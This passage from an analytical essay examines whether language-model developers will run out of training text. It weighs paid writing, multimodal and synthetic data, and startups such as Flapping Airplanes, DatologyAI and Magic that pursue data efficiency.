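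People could also write more for pay. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Villalobos and colleagues thought this uneconomical for general text. The cost looks less extreme beside the $750 billion compute bill that Parekh mentions for Anthropic alone. But nobody writes well at that speed all day, so it makes more sense to pay specialists for smaller amounts of scarce material.

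The researchers estimate that images and video would add about 1,650 trillion tokens, counting each image or second of video as 30 tokens. If these tokens were as useful as text, they would delay the point when training data runs out by about two years. The experiments with children's video and captioned photographs give little reason to expect them to be as useful for learning language.

Models can generate text without a fixed limit. OpenAI's models were already producing about 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues consider synthetic data one of the most promising ways to overcome a shortage, because it has worked well where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. They found mixed evidence for ordinary language, since models trained repeatedly on their own output can begin to produce bland, repetitive text. Unchecked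 machine writing on the web also causes problems for developers. DeepSeek filtered bulk-generated and templated pages out of its web data for V4, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

### Companies working on data efficiency

Several new companies are betting that the shortage will make data efficiency valuable. Q Labs wrote in March 2026 that data would eventually limit progress more than compute would, since compute grows much faster and current scaling laws call for more of both. It has published more results, including the Slowrun records, than most of the others, but its experiments used far too little text to show that a leading developer could use the method.

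Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco laboratory founded in late 2025, wants to train models with less data and less computing power, and plans to sell the technology to other AI companies. It raised $1 billion in October 2026, nine months after a first round of $180 million, according to *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026). It has no product yet. The only concrete project the article describes is a new version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips, which would save computing power but would not reduce the amount of text needed for training.

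In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, Cahn, writing for Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, makes a stronger claim about the shortage: "There is only one Internet, and we've run out of it." DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are only about a third of the distinct, usable text in the 2024 estimate, so this claim is premature unless the closed companies have used far more. Cahn also favours research that may take five to ten years to produce results. A discovery between 2031 and 2036 would come after the text had been fully used in most of the cases above, though it could still be very valuable to developers who had been relying on old text.

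Other new laboratories have related aims. Stanciuc mentions Flourish, which was seeking about $500 million for brain-inspired AI that uses less energy, and LeCun's AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March. Sutton and Javed's Oak Lab would also reduce the need for text if its agents could learn from their own experience.

DatologyAI sells a different service, choosing and preparing training data. Its chief executive, Ari Morcos, argues in *Data Quality is the Compute Multiplier* (2026) that better data lets a model learn more from each token. That helps a customer who is short of compute more than one who is short of text, because selection discards text. Villalobos and colleagues expected only modest gains from selection, probably limited by how much of a dataset harms performance. In one study they cite, selection helped about as much as having 20 per cent more text.

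In the most striking large-scale result, Magic reports that its model matches DeepSeek-V4-Pro's loss per byte on private code with about a forty-eighth of the compute. The company attributes this to dozens of changes to the network, optimiser, training objective and choice of data. It presents the result as a compute saving and does not give the number of training tokens.

The model probably also needed much less text, though Magic would have to publish its token count to settle the question. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the compute would cover DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens only if the model used about a billion parameters for each one, compared with DeepSeek's 49 billion. If it used 20 billion, it trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens, a twentieth of DeepSeek's total. Part of that difference would come from Magic's focus on code and research, since it deliberately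 gives less weight to subjects such as local news and sport. Even so, if a model this large learned several times more from each token, that would be better evidence than any of the small experiments.
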